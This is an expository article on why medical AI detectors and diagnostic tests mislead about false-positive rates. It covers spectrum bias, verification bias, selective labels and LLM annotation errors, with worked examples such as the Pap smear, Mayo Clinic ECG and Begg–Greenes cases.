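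Data on the Pap smear, which looks for abnormal cells from the cervix, can fill in the formula. Elie and Coste (2008), in *A methodological framework to distinguish spectrum effects from spectrum biases*, analysed 1,781 French women who had both a smear and a direct examination of the cervix, with a biopsy if anything looked abnormal. Of the women without disease, 1,250 had come for routine screening, and the smear's false-positive rate among them was 6%. Doctors had referred the other 176 because of an earlier abnormal smear, and the false-positive rate among these was 40%. The overall rate is therefore

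(1,250/1,426) × 0.06 + (176/1,426) × 0.40 ≈ 0.10

The referred women made up 12% of the negatives but accounted for nearly half of the false positives, so the overall specificity of 90% is too high for them and too low for the other negatives.

Some of the gap came from the people reading the slides. When pathologists reread them without knowing the women's histories, the false-positive rates were 8% in screening and 23% in the referral clinics, still an almost threefold difference. This second comparison is more relevant to a detector that receives only an image.

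### Effect or bias

Elie and Coste call it a spectrum effect when sensitivity or specificity differs between groups of patients, and a spectrum bias when the likelihood ratios differ as well. Suppose a test flags 80% of patients with the disease and 10% of those without it in one group, and 64% and 8% in another. The likelihood ratio of a flag is 8 in both groups, so at the same prevalence a flagged patient is equally likely to have the disease in either group. By contrast, the likelihood ratio of a positive smear in routine reading was 12.3 among screened women and 2.3 among referred women. A doctor who applied the screening figure to a referred woman with a positive smear would overstate her odds of disease about fivefold.

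Mulherin and Miller proposed in 2002 that variation in a test's accuracy between patient groups should not be called a bias, since it does not mislead anyone who analyses the groups separately. Usher-Smith and colleagues also prefer "spectrum effect", because tests inherently vary in this way. On this view, a detector with low specificity among look-alikes is not necessarily badly made, but it is a mistake to assume that a figure measured on one mix of cases will hold for another.

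### Why correcting for prevalence does not help

The prior-shift correction subtracts the same constant from every case's log odds. It works only if the likelihood ratio LR(x) is the same in training and in use. The denominator of LR(x) is the frequency of features x among negatives, which is the average of their frequencies within each kind of negative, weighted by how common that kind is. Changing the mix of negatives therefore changes LR(x), by a factor that depends on x.

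For example, suppose two findings on a scan each appear in half of the positives and 1% of healthy people. Among patients with a related disease, finding A appears in 40% and finding B in 1%. The developer uses only healthy people as negatives in training, but 10% of the negatives in the hospital have the related disease.

| | Frequency among hospital negatives | LR in training | LR in the hospital | Probability after prior-shift correction to 2% | Correct probability |
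|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding A | 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 40% = 4.9% | 50 | 10 | 51% | 17% |
| Finding B | 1% | 50 | 50 | 51% | 51% |

After the prior-shift correction, the model gives both findings a probability of 51%. This is correct for B but three times the correct value of 17% for A. Subtracting a larger constant to correct A would also lower B to 17%. The model needs training examples of the related disease to separate the two findings.

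### Studies with separate cases and controls

A case-control study of a test recruits people with the disease from one place and people without it from another. Pavlou, Kurtz and Song (2021), in *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, explain that this makes a test look more accurate than it is, because the patients tend to be the most severely ill, which raises sensitivity, and the controls tend to be unusually healthy, which raises specificity.

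Usher-Smith and colleagues give a hypothetical example of a family doctor who wants a test for bacterial infection in patients with coughs and colds. One study compares 40 infected patients from an ear, nose and throat clinic with 60 controls from an orthopaedic clinic, and reports a sensitivity and a specificity of 97%. In the doctor's practice, where 10% of these patients are infected, a positive result would then mean a 78% probability of infection. A second study tests the general population and reports a sensitivity of 72% and a specificity of 92%, which makes the probability 50% at the same prevalence.

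Lijmer, Mol and colleagues (1999), in *Empirical Evidence of Design-Related Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Tests*, measured the effect in 184 studies covering 218 tests. They used the diagnostic odds ratio, which is the odds of a flag among positives divided by the odds of a flag among negatives. This ratio was 3.0 times as high when a study drew its controls separately from its cases (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 4.5). That is roughly the difference between a test with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, which has a ratio of 81, and a test with 84% for both, which has a ratio of about 28.

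Later estimates were less clear. The online Catalog of Bias entry *Spectrum bias* cites a review in which studies that compared severe cases with healthy controls had a ratio 4.9 times as high, but the confidence interval ran from 0.6 to 37 because only five studies had this design. Other case-control designs gave about the same results as studies that recruited everyone together. Across 705 studies in 49 meta-analyses, case-control designs had no statistically significant effect on average, but the effect varied widely between tests. The weighted formula would predict this, because recruiting controls separately does not inflate specificity if the controls include the right look-alikes in the right proportions.

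Developers of medical AI often use the riskier kind of training set, with few or no borderline and look-alike cases. *Artificial intelligence in central nervous system autoimmune diseases* describes models trained on patients with clear-cut diagnoses and either healthy controls or patients with a limited set of look-alike diseases. According to *Artificial Intelligence for Tuberculosis Screening and Detection*, data sets from vendors may contain an unusually high share of X-rays showing obvious disease.

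There is less direct evidence on whether this inflates the results of AI studies, and some of it suggests the opposite. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Medical Imaging–Based Artificial Intelligence for Osteonecrosis* pools studies of models that detect dying bone in the hip. Specificity was 93% in the eight studies with healthy controls and 96% in the four whose controls had other diseases. The confidence intervals overlap, and each study tested a different model. If the models in the second group were also trained on other hip diseases, they may have been better at telling those diseases apart from osteonecrosis.

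### Why specificity is often lower where disease is common

The evidence mostly suggests that conventional tests raise fewer false alarms per healthy person when they move from a high-prevalence clinic to the general population. Among 6,909 accuracy studies in Cochrane reviews, none of them case-control studies, specificity tended to be lower where prevalence was higher. The odds that a healthy person tested negative were 0.47 times as high in the quarter of studies with the highest prevalence as in the quarter with the lowest. If specificity is 90% in the lowest quarter, this means about 81% in the highest.

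Referral explains much of this pattern. Family doctors send on the patients who might have the disease, so a specialist's negatives are mostly look-alikes, as with the Pap smear. When a test developed in such a clinic is used in the general population, the negatives are easier and its specificity rises. A test developed on severe cases and healthy volunteers also comes from a high-prevalence sample, but that sample's negatives are easy, so the test's specificity falls in ordinary use. Predicting which way the false-positive rate will move therefore requires knowing what kinds of negatives the training set contains, not just its prevalence.

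Even the referral pattern has many exceptions. Vijfschagt, Burger and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in sensitivity and specificity of diverse diagnostic tests across health-care settings*, compared 13 tests in patients referred to a specialist and in patients seeking help for the first time, and found no rule that held for all tests. For five of the seven signs and symptoms they studied, specificity was lower before referral, although most of the differences were small enough to be due to chance. A stool test for bowel disease, at its lower cut-off, had a specificity 19 percentage points lower before referral.

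A model can also miss too many cases when it is used on a different population. *Explainable machine learning and multivariable logistic regression* describes a model for chronic lung disease in postmenopausal women, developed on an American sample in which 9.8% had the disease. In a Chinese hospital, where 17.1% had it, the model detected only 36.9% of cases at its original threshold. There were 2.8 times as many cases as the model predicted, so its average predicted risk was about 6%, lower than the 9.8% prevalence in its training data. The higher prevalence alone would have produced only 1.7 times as many cases as predicted. The remaining error must come from differences in the patients or in how the two samples recorded features and diagnoses.

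### The Mayo Clinic experiment

Tseng, Shelly-Cohen and colleagues (2021), in *Spectrum bias in algorithms derived by artificial intelligence*, tested the effect of leaving out difficult cases. They used records of 258,607 Mayo Clinic patients who had an electrocardiogram (ECG) and, within the next 180 days, an ultrasound scan of the heart. The ultrasound showed whether each patient had severe aortic stenosis, and a neural network predicted this from the ECG alone. About 2.6% had severe stenosis.

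The researchers trained one network on the whole spectrum of patients, labeling those with severe stenosis positive and everyone else negative. They trained the other, the extreme-spectrum network, after removing all patients with mild or moderate stenosis, a leaking aortic or mitral valve, or a narrowed mitral valve. For each network, they chose the threshold that maximized the sum of sensitivity and specificity on validation cases selected the same way as its training cases. The precision figures below follow from Bayes' rule at a prevalence of 2.5%, the share of the 102,926 test patients who had severe stenosis.

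| Network trained on | Tested on | AUROC | Sensitivity | Specificity | Precision at 2.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme spectrum | Extreme spectrum | 0.91 | 84% | 84% | 0.12 |
| Extreme spectrum | Whole spectrum | 0.86 | 83% | 73% | 0.07 |
| Whole spectrum | Whole spectrum | 0.87 | 80% | 81% | 0.10 |

A clinic that relied on the first row would expect 21 correct alerts and 156 false ones among 1,000 patients. With its real mix of patients, it would get the same 21 correct alerts but 263 false ones. The diagnostic odds ratio is about twice as high in the first row as in the second, a somewhat smaller inflation than the average Lijmer and colleagues found.

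Two checks by Tseng and colleagues support spectrum as the explanation. The whole-spectrum network had more training data, so they retrained it on a random subset as small as the extreme-spectrum cohort, and its AUROC was still 0.87. They also tested the whole-spectrum network on the extreme-spectrum patients and got an AUROC of 0.88, so the move to a different cohort did not by itself make a network worse.

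Borderline stenosis can explain only part of the increase in false positives. Patients with mild or moderate stenosis made up just 9.5% of the negatives in the whole-spectrum test set. Even if the network had flagged all of them, and had flagged the other 90.5% at the old rate of 16%, the false-positive rate would have been 0.905 × 0.16 + 0.095 × 1 = 24%, below the actual 27%. Some of the additional false positives must have come from other patients, most likely look-alikes with the other valve diseases that the extreme-spectrum cohort had excluded.

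The experiment is weaker evidence that the training set caused the drop in performance. Sensitivity and specificity add up to 168 points in the first row of the table, 156 in the second and 161 in the third. So the extreme-spectrum network lost 12 points when tested on the full range of patients, but a network trained on that range scored only 5 points higher. The other 7 points reflect how hard these patients are to classify from an ECG, whatever the training set.

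A better threshold might also have recovered some of those 5 points. The two networks ranked the same patients almost equally well (AUROCs of 0.86 and 0.87), and Tseng and colleagues tested the extreme-spectrum network only at the threshold they had chosen on easy cases. In this experiment, the easy cases did harm mainly by giving a false idea of the network's accuracy and leading to a threshold too low for real patients. A hospital could discover both problems by testing the network on a representative sample of its own patients, and could correct the threshold without retraining.

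This is one experiment on one disease, and Tseng and colleagues expect other diseases and models to give different results. An ECG shows a narrowed valve only indirectly, so the network may have had little more to learn. With CT scans, where a radiologist can often see the difference between a clot and a lymph node, leaving out look-alikes could harm the ranking more.

### When the detector learns where a case came from

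When all the positives come from one hospital and all the negatives from another, a model can tell them apart without learning anything about the disease. Hospitals differ in their scanners, their image processing and the letters that radiographers place at the edge of an X-ray, and any of these differences predicts the label.

The best-known examples date from the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. Developers needed X-rays of infected lungs quickly, so many took positive cases from new public collections of COVID-19 images and negative cases from older archives. One popular set of negatives consisted of children aged one to five, while the COVID-19 patients were mostly adults, so a model could do well by recognizing children. Maguolo and Nanni blacked out the middle of the images, including most of the lungs, and found that a network could still tell the collections apart. DeGrave, Janizek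 and Lee reported in 2021 that such detectors looked highly accurate on images from the collections they had trained on but did much worse on images from new hospitals. That year, Roberts and colleagues reviewed 62 papers on COVID-19 detection and prognosis from X-rays and CT scans, and judged none of the models fit for clinical use.

Such a detector will score nearly every patient higher, and produce more false alarms, at a hospital whose images resemble the collection that supplied the positives, and will miss real cases where the images resemble the collection that supplied the negatives. When every image in the hospital has the same misleading feature, the scores all shift by roughly the same amount. Recalibration on local cases can remove that shift, but it does not supply what the model failed to learn about the disease. The misleading feature may also vary within the hospital. Staff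 use portable X-ray machines for patients who are too ill to leave their beds, so a model that associates portable images with disease will produce more false alarms among the sickest patients who do not have the disease.

A case-control test cannot detect this error if its cases and controls come from the same two sources as the training data. The model then passes the test by telling the sources apart, as it did in training. Taking positives and negatives from the same hospital, scanner and period removes the most obvious shortcuts.

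### What look-alike negatives add, and what they cost

Training on borderline and look-alike negatives can reduce false positives, but how much it helps depends on whether the input contains enough information to tell those cases from positives.

Look-alike cases can teach a model a distinction it did not need before, provided the data contains one. For example, a related disease may resemble the target disease but leave some other mark on the scan. A model trained only on healthy negatives does not need that mark to separate its training cases, but a model also trained on the related disease can learn to use it. If it does, its AUROC on a realistic mix of cases rises, and false alarms fall without more missed cases.

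If the input lacks the information needed to tell look-alikes from true positives, adding look-alikes to the training set only lowers the model's confidence. For example, an ECG is unlikely to show whether blood passes the valve at 3.9 metres per second or at 4.0, the cut-off for a positive case. Adding patients at 3.9 to the negatives lowers the scores of everyone near the cut-off, including those at 4.0. The lower scores may be more accurate, but the detector will miss more positives if the score threshold stays the same.

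The Mayo Clinic results look more like the second situation. On the same 102,926 test patients, training on the whole spectrum raised specificity from 73% to 81% and lowered sensitivity from 83% to 80%. That means about 8,000 fewer false alarms and about 80 more missed cases of severe stenosis, or roughly 100 false alarms avoided for each additional missed case. Whether this is an improvement depends on whether catching one severe stenosis justifies 100 unnecessary ultrasound scans. AUROC improved by only 0.01. On the extreme-spectrum patients, the whole-spectrum network had an AUROC of 0.88, compared with 0.91 for the network trained on them, so learning from difficult patients may have made it slightly worse at easy ones.

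Developers can also add too many look-alikes. Suppose 50 patients have an embolism that looks like a lymph node, and 150 patients without an embolism have a lymph node that looks the same. A patient with this appearance has a 50/200 = 25% probability of an embolism. If a developer triples the number of look-alike lymph nodes in the training set, the model learns a probability of 50/500 = 10%. A hospital that checks patients with a probability of at least 20% will then miss all 50 embolisms, even though the true probability is above its threshold.

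This is the reverse of the prevalence error in the previous section, but it affects only one kind of case. Lowering the threshold to 10% would catch the 50 missed embolisms, but it would also flag other patients whose true risk is between 10% and 20%. A developer who knows how many look-alikes were added can instead give each one a third of the usual weight when calibrating the model. The model still learns from the added examples, and its probabilities match the real mix of patients.

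Look-alikes also need reliable labels, which are hardest to get for these cases. If some of the supposed lymph nodes are clots that a radiologist misread, the model learns to ignore real clots. Tseng and colleagues avoided some doubtful labels by excluding patients whose measurements disagreed with the physician's conclusion. This left even their whole-spectrum cohort without some of the most ambiguous patients, so its 81% specificity may be slightly too high.

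## Cases that never receive a confirmed label

Developers can train and test a detector only on cases with confirmed labels. In medicine, confirming a label usually takes a second, more accurate test, called the reference standard, such as a biopsy. Many reference standards are invasive, risky or expensive, so doctors reserve them for patients who already seem likely to be ill. The cases with confirmed labels are therefore a skewed sample, even if the original group of patients was representative.

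### Three faults in verification

Partial verification means that only some patients get the reference standard. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* (de Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of PET scans used to look for spreading cancer before surgery on the oesophagus. Doctors can biopsy a bright spot on the scan, but if the scan shows nothing, they have no site to biopsy.

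Differential verification means that different patients get different reference standards. In PIOPED, a study of a lung scan for embolism, 131 patients had normal or nearly normal scans. Of these, 57 had an angiogram, an X-ray of the arteries after an injection of dye. The other 74 did not, but they showed no sign of an embolism during the following year. Pavlou and colleagues report that the scan correctly ruled out embolism in 91% of the patients who had angiograms, and in 96% of all 131 if the others are counted as free of embolism. A year without symptoms is a weaker test than an angiogram, since a small clot can dissolve unnoticed.

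Incorporation bias arises when the result of the test being evaluated helps determine the reference diagnosis. One study measured how well X-rays and CT scans detect a blocked shunt, a tube that drains fluid from the brain. Its reference standard was the neurosurgeons' decision to operate, which they made after looking at those same images. This overlap makes both sensitivity and specificity look too high. An AI detector will also look too accurate if the radiologists who settle the final diagnosis have already seen its alerts.

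### Partial verification on 10,000 people

Suppose a detector with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity screens 10,000 people, of whom 5% have the disease. Doctors verify everyone it flags and a random 10% of the rest.

| | Disease | No disease | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, all verified | 400 | 950 | 1,350 |
| Not flagged, verified | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Not flagged, never verified | 90 | 7,695 | 7,785 |

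A researcher who drops the last row calculates a sensitivity of 400/410, or 97.6%, because that row contains 90 of the 100 missed cases. The calculated specificity is 855/1,805, or 47.4%, because the row also contains most of the correctly cleared people. Prevalence among the verified people is 410/2,215, or 18.5%.

The detector therefore seems to raise false alarms on more than half of healthy people, when the true figure is one in ten. Precision is still correct at 400/1,350, or 29.6%. De Groot and colleagues explain that this holds as long as doctors use only the test result to choose whom to verify.

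If the researcher instead counts the 7,785 unverified people as healthy, specificity is 90.1%, which is almost exactly right, but sensitivity is still too high at 97.6%. The Gustave Roussy study had this pattern, so its false-positive rate is more trustworthy than its sensitivity.

Partial verification is also easy to overlook in reviews that summarize accuracy with the diagnostic odds ratio. In the example, the true ratio is (400/100)/(950/8,550) = 36, and the ratio among verified people is (400/10)/(950/855), which is also 36 because the errors in sensitivity and specificity cancel. Lijmer and colleagues found no average effect of partial verification on this ratio (1.0 times as high, 95% confidence interval 0.8 to 1.3), and Pavlou and colleagues suggest such cancellation as a possible reason. Differential verification, which can inflate both sensitivity and specificity, made the ratio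 2.2 times as high.

### The Begg–Greenes correction

Begg and Greenes published a way to undo the error in 1983. It uses the verified people to estimate how many of the unverified ones have the disease:

1. Among verified people, calculate the share with the disease separately for each test result. Here it is p_1 = 400/1,350 = 29.6% for flagged people and p_0 = 10/865 = 1.16% for the others.
2. Apply each share to everyone with that result, verified or not. The n_1 = 1,350 flagged people include 400 with the disease, and the n_0 = 8,650 others include an estimated 100.
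3. Calculate the measures from the completed counts:

sensitivity = n_1 p_1 / (n_1 p_1 + n_0 p_0) = 400/500 = 80%

specificity = n_0 (1 − p_0) / (n_1 (1 − p_1) + n_0 (1 − p_0)) = 8,550/9,500 = 90%

The correction assumes that, among people with the same test result, those with and without the disease are equally likely to be verified. The random 10% sample guarantees this, but it may not hold when doctors choose whom to verify. If doctors had picked 865 unflagged people partly for their symptoms, they might have found 30 with the disease instead of 10. The corrected estimates would then be 300 missed cases among the unflagged and a sensitivity of 57%.

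The estimate of 100 missed cases is also imprecise because it comes from only 10 verified ones. If chance had produced 5 or 15 instead, the estimated sensitivity would have been 89% or 73%. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate when there are few false negatives* is a simulation study of this problem.

Both difficulties appear in the real data that *Correcting for partial verification bias in diagnostic accuracy studies* (Arifin and Yusof, 2025) uses as an example. Doctors gave 2,688 patients a SPECT scan, which shows blood flow in the heart, and sent 471 of them for angiography to verify the result. They verified 30% of the patients with a positive scan and only 3.5% of those with a negative one.

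| Analysis | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Verified patients only | 97.5% | 14.4% |
| Begg–Greenes | 81.9% | 59.2% |
| Model in which verification may also depend on the disease itself | 71.2% | 64.4% |

The scan's false-alarm rate looked high mostly because of how patients were chosen for verification. The corrected sensitivity is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 68% to 93%, because it depends on just five patients who had the disease despite a negative scan. Researchers cannot tell from the data whether the second or the third row is closer to the truth, because they would need to know why doctors sent some patients for angiography and not others. If the records contain those reasons, researchers can include them in the correction, so de Groot and colleagues advise collecting as much information as possible about what drives referral.

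### Training on the verified cases

A developer who trains on the same records faces the same choice between dropping the unverified people and counting them as healthy.

Dropping them raises the implied prevalence, from 5% to 18.5% in the example. Whether this causes over-detection depends on what the model can see. Take all the patients whose input to the model looks like x. Let a(x) be the chance that doctors verify such a patient who has the disease, and b(x) the chance that they verify one who does not. Bayes' rule gives

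odds of disease among verified patients = odds among all patients × a(x)/b(x)

If doctors decide using only the information in x, they treat diseased and healthy patients with the same x alike, so a(x) equals b(x) and the ratio is 1. A model given the first detector's result as an input learns a risk of 29.6% for flagged people and 1.2% for everyone else. Both figures are correct for the whole population, even though the training set has an inflated prevalence.

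Here the prior-shift correction would lower the flagged group's risk from the correct 29.6% to 9%, because it would divide all the odds by about 4.3, the amount by which verification inflated them overall. The correction assumes that positives look the same in the training set as in the population, and that negatives do too, but verification by test result changes how both groups look. The healthy people in the verified set are mostly those the detector wrongly flagged. Before correcting for prevalence, a developer therefore needs to know how the extra positives got into the training set.

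"In principle" matters here because the model also needs some verified cases of every kind. If doctors never verify the diagnosis for patients with a certain appearance, the training set contains no outcomes for them and the model has to extrapolate. In *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) argue that standard adjustments for biased samples often fail for this kind of data, even when the records contain everything that influenced the decisions.

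Counting unverified people as healthy produces the opposite error. In the example, 90 people with the disease enter the training set as negatives. The model then learns a risk of 10/8,650, or 0.12%, for unflagged people, a tenth of the true figure. *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (Chang, Sjoding and Wiens, 2022) reports that many models for sepsis and for infections caught in hospital use such labels. One reason to use them is that a model trained only on tested patients may not work for untested ones.

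The error is worse for groups that doctors test less often than others at the same risk, as has happened to women with suspected heart disease. Medical records can also hide the error. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) note in *Observed, Curated, Reused* that as clinical findings pass into publications and databases, symptoms nobody looked for become hard to distinguish from symptoms a doctor ruled out.

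### Suspicion that the model cannot see

Doctors usually have more information about a patient than the model does. A doctor may hear a patient describe his pain, notice that he is sweating, and order a test even though his scan looks normal. When doctors choose whom to test this way, a(x) is larger than b(x), and a model trained on tested patients overestimates the risk.

Suppose 1,000 patients have a normal-looking scan and 100 have a mildly abnormal one. Doctors test everyone with an abnormal scan, but test patients with a normal scan only if their symptoms are worrying.

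| Scan | Patients | With disease | Tested | Tested, with disease | Risk the model learns | True risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1,000 | 20 | 100 | 15 | 15% | 2% |
| Mildly abnormal | 100 | 10 | 100 | 10 | 10% | 10% |

The model's risk estimate for a normal scan is more than seven times the true value and higher than its estimate for an abnormal scan. Subtracting a constant from the log odds cannot fix this, because the distortion differs between the two rows. Testing the model on other verified patients from the same hospital would not reveal the error, because its estimates are correct among those patients.

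Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026), in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, found signs of such a reversal in ECGs from a hospital emergency department. They trained three models on patients whose coronary arteries doctors had examined through a catheter, to predict which patients would then have a procedure to reopen or bypass an artery. The AUROCs for this task were 0.74 to 0.77. Among patients who had neither this examination nor a stress test, the researchers checked the scores against deaths and other serious heart problems in the next 30 days, and the AUROCs were 0.38 to 0.48, slightly worse than guessing. These deaths and heart problems followed 49.7% of visits in the examined group and 12.7% in the group with neither test.

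Part of that drop may come from the change of outcome, because people die within a month for many reasons unrelated to a blocked artery. A second experiment keeps the outcome fixed and changes only the training label. The researchers trained models on ECGs from patients at a hospital in Chongqing who had all undergone angiography, then applied the models to the same untested emergency patients. The model trained to detect complete blockages, which often alter the ECG, had an AUROC of 0.71. The model trained to detect unstable angina, in which the heart is short of blood but the ECG can look normal, had an AUROC of 0.31. Serious events followed in 5.7% of the tenth of patients with the highest unstable angina scores and 34.3% of the tenth with the lowest, so a hospital that flagged the highest scores would have flagged some of its lowest-risk patients.

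Schubert and colleagues attribute the reversal to doctors' suspicion, but the Chongqing labels could also explain it. The negatives for the angina model included patients with heart attacks, whose ECGs tend to be abnormal, so the model may have learned to associate normal-looking ECGs with angina just to tell it from heart attacks. The experiment cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

Their simulation isolates the effect of suspicion by varying how strongly testing depended on a clinical sign missing from the model's input. In 70% of the positive cases, the disease left no trace in that input. The model ranked untested patients better than chance when testing was random, but its AUROC fell to 0.38, worse than chance, when testing was fully targeted, even though its probabilities were perfect for tested patients. Reweighting the tested patients by their true chance of being tested,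 which took the hidden sign into account, prevented this reversal, but reweighting by the chance of testing given the model's input alone did not. Developers rarely know the true chance, but they can add the missing information to the input or train the model to find only the forms of the disease that its input can show.

### Selective labels outside medicine

Computer scientists and economists have studied the same problem in bail decisions, in *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) and in a 2018 paper by Kleinberg and colleagues. When a judge jails a defendant before trial, no one can observe whether that defendant would have returned to court. If judges jail some people for courtroom behaviour that the file does not record, the released defendants are safer than jailed defendants with identical files. A model trained on the released defendants will then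 underestimate the risk of releasing the others.

The direction of the error thus depends on which cases get a label. A model trained on tested patients tends to overestimate risk, because doctors test the patients who worry them. Judges release the defendants who worry them least, so a model trained on released defendants tends to underestimate risk. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (Chang and Wiens, 2024) lists further examples, including loans, financial audits and social media moderation. Reviewing only the AI activity that a monitor has flagged also leaves the rest without labels.

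Differences between decision-makers can help fill in missing outcomes. If a court assigns cases more or less at random, a lenient judge releases some defendants whom a strict judge would have jailed, and their outcomes show what might have happened if the strict judge had released similar defendants. Doctors who order many tests could likewise provide results for the kinds of patients other doctors leave untested. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) develops this idea but calls the assumptions needed to recover a model's exact error rate overly strong.

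### When the model's flags choose the next labels

Once a detector is in use, its alerts influence which cases doctors check. If the hospital later retrains it on the results of those checks, the first version's mistakes shape the second version's training data.

In the example with 10,000 people, suppose doctors check all 1,350 flagged people and nobody else. If the developer retrains on only these cases, 29.6% of the new training set is positive, and every negative is someone who resembled a positive. This gives the new model plenty of training on the old model's false alarms. But the training set includes no ordinary healthy people, so nothing in it keeps their scores low, and the new model may flag many of them.

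If the developer adds the unflagged people as negatives, the new model is trained to classify the 100 missed cases as healthy. It then scores similar patients lower, doctors check fewer of them, and the next training set contains even fewer positives of that kind. Chang and colleagues describe this loop for patient groups that doctors already test too little. The loop reduces false alarms but increases missed disease, even though the hospital's records show very few missed cases.

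Verifying a random sample of unflagged cases breaks the loop in both versions. If doctors check 10% of them, the developer can restore the true proportions by giving each checked case a weight of 10 in training, which yields 400 + 10 × 10 = 500 people with the disease among 10,000. This requires 865 examinations to find ten people with the disease. A hospital might accept that for a second reading of a scan but is unlikely to for an invasive procedure.

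### Human readers

Even a case that someone has checked can carry a wrong label. A radiologist who knows that half the scans in a collection contain a clot has good reason to call a doubtful shadow a clot. If such a shadow is three times as common with a clot as without one, the probability of a clot is 75% in that collection, but 6% in a hospital where 2% of scans contain one. The radiologist's labels therefore reflect the collection's enriched prevalence. The formula for prior shift cannot correct this, because healthy patients with doubtful shadows are now labeled positive in the data.

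This follows from Bayes' rule, but how strongly real readers respond to such knowledge is less certain. One indication is that pathologists in the Pap smear study flagged far fewer of the healthy referred women when they did not know the women's histories. A similar problem, diagnostic review bias, arises when the person who reads the reference test knows the result of the test under study. Pavlou and colleagues point out that a positive result may make that person search harder for disease. Researchers can avoid this bias by hiding the result from the person who reads the reference test.

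Errors in the reference standard can also make correct alerts look false. In an early COVID-19 study, chest CT had a specificity of 25% when researchers compared it with a single PCR test. PCR can miss early infections, so some of the patients counted as false positives were probably infected.

### Language models as annotators

Large collections of scans contain too many cases for people to label by hand, so developers often use software to extract labels from radiologists' written reports. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that these automated labels have substantial error rates. Developers often test a model against labels from the same software that supplied its training labels, so the test counts the model's answer as correct when it repeats one of the software's mistakes.

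Language models now do some of the labeling, and for rare diseases their false positives matter most. In *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations on Evaluation*, Chavoshi, Trivedi and colleagues (2025) simulated 10,000 cases with a prevalence of 10%. An annotator with perfect sensitivity and 90% specificity labels all 1,000 diseased cases positive, along with 900 healthy ones. A flawless detector flags only the 1,000 diseased cases, so its sensitivity appears to be 53% when measured against the 1,900 positive labels.

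Training on such labels causes over-detection. If the annotator's errors are random, a model learns

learned probability = p × annotator's sensitivity + (1 − p) × annotator's false-positive rate

where p is the true probability. With this annotator, a patient whose true risk is 2% gets 11.8%, and nobody gets less than 10%. Random errors at least leave the ranking intact. If the annotator makes the same mistake about the same kind of case, the model learns to flag that kind of case.

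Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026) documented errors of this second type in *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*. They were studying whether a language model trained on medical notes reveals patients' diagnoses, such as depression or HIV. OpenAI's GPT-5 judged whether each note the model generated attributed a given diagnosis to the patient. One of the researchers labelled 300 of the notes without seeing GPT-5's answers, and the two agreed on 85% of them. GPT-5 missed no positives, but 19 of its 51 positive verdicts were false.

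Most of the wrong positive verdicts relied on symptoms alone. The judge cited only symptoms in 18 of the positive verdicts, and 15 of these were wrong, compared with 4 of the other 33, in which it cited a stated diagnosis or a medication. The researchers then reviewed every verdict based on symptoms alone. They reversed 890 of 1,084 for the generated notes and 118 of 186 for the patients' real records, which were supposed to provide the correct answers.

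Many of the false verdicts arose because the judge followed instructions that defined "positive" loosely. It had to answer "positive" if the note attributed symptoms of the diagnosis to the patient, or if a reader could reasonably guess that the patient had it. The human annotator counted a note as positive only if it asserted the diagnosis. A stricter prompt might have prevented these false verdicts.

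## When general AI models report disease that is not there

The detectors for clots or narrowed valves each learned one task from labelled cases, so their developers could count the positives. GPT-5 is a general-purpose model that learned from a huge collection of text and images, and users describe the task in a prompt. Nobody chose what share of cases would be positive for each disease, but any probability that such a model gives for a disease depends on an implicit share.

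One hypothesis is that this implied prevalence is too high. Case reports, exam questions and textbook chapters are nearly always about people who are ill. Journals have little reason to publish the case of a patient with a cough but no disease, and exam questions usually call for a diagnosis. A model trained on such sources has seen few healthy patients, so it may give disease too high a probability when a user submits a healthy person's records or scans.

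### What the models learn from

*Seeds of Stereotypes* (2024), a study of how online text links diseases with race and gender, points out that developers rarely disclose their training data. Outsiders therefore cannot count the healthy patients in it. Some open collections consist mostly of sick people. *Hurtful Words* (2020), a study of bias in language models for clinical text, describes hospital data in which 93% of the samples for one task had at least one disease.

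Any particular disease was much less common in those data. About 33% of the samples had coronary or other heart disease, 11% had chronic kidney disease and 7% had an acute disease of the brain's blood vessels, such as a stroke. A model trained on these patients would learn that most patients have some disease, but that any one disease is usually absent. If so, false alarms should be more common when a user asks what is wrong with a patient than when the user asks about a single named disease.

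The review *Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (2025) warns that common conditions can dominate medical training data, leaving models with little exposure to rare ones. The implied prevalence could then be too low for rare diseases and too high for some others.

### Early tests of probability estimates

Rodman, Buckley and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence vs Clinician Performance in Estimating Probabilities of Diagnoses*, gave GPT-4 five short cases that 553 clinicians had already answered in a survey. The model had to estimate the probability of disease before a test, after a positive result and after a negative one. The researchers ran each prompt 100 times and compared the median answers with reference ranges from the scientific literature. For four of the cases, the estimates before the test and after a positive result were:

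| Case | Before: reference | GPT-4 | Clinicians | After positive: reference | GPT-4 | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 25–42% | 72% | 80% | 46–65% | 95% | 95% |
| Breast cancer | 0.2–0.3% | 1% | 5% | 3–9% | 8% | 50% |
| Reduced blood flow to the heart | 1–4% | 3% | 10% | 2–11% | 69% | 70% |
| Bacteria in the urine without symptoms | 0–1% | 26% | 20% | 0–8% | 90% | 80% |

Of the 12 estimates, including those made after a negative result, GPT-4's median was above the reference range in 10 and never below it. The clinicians' median was above the range in all 12. Doctors write much of the medical text that models learn from, so a model could pick up their overestimates even from text with the right proportion of healthy patients.

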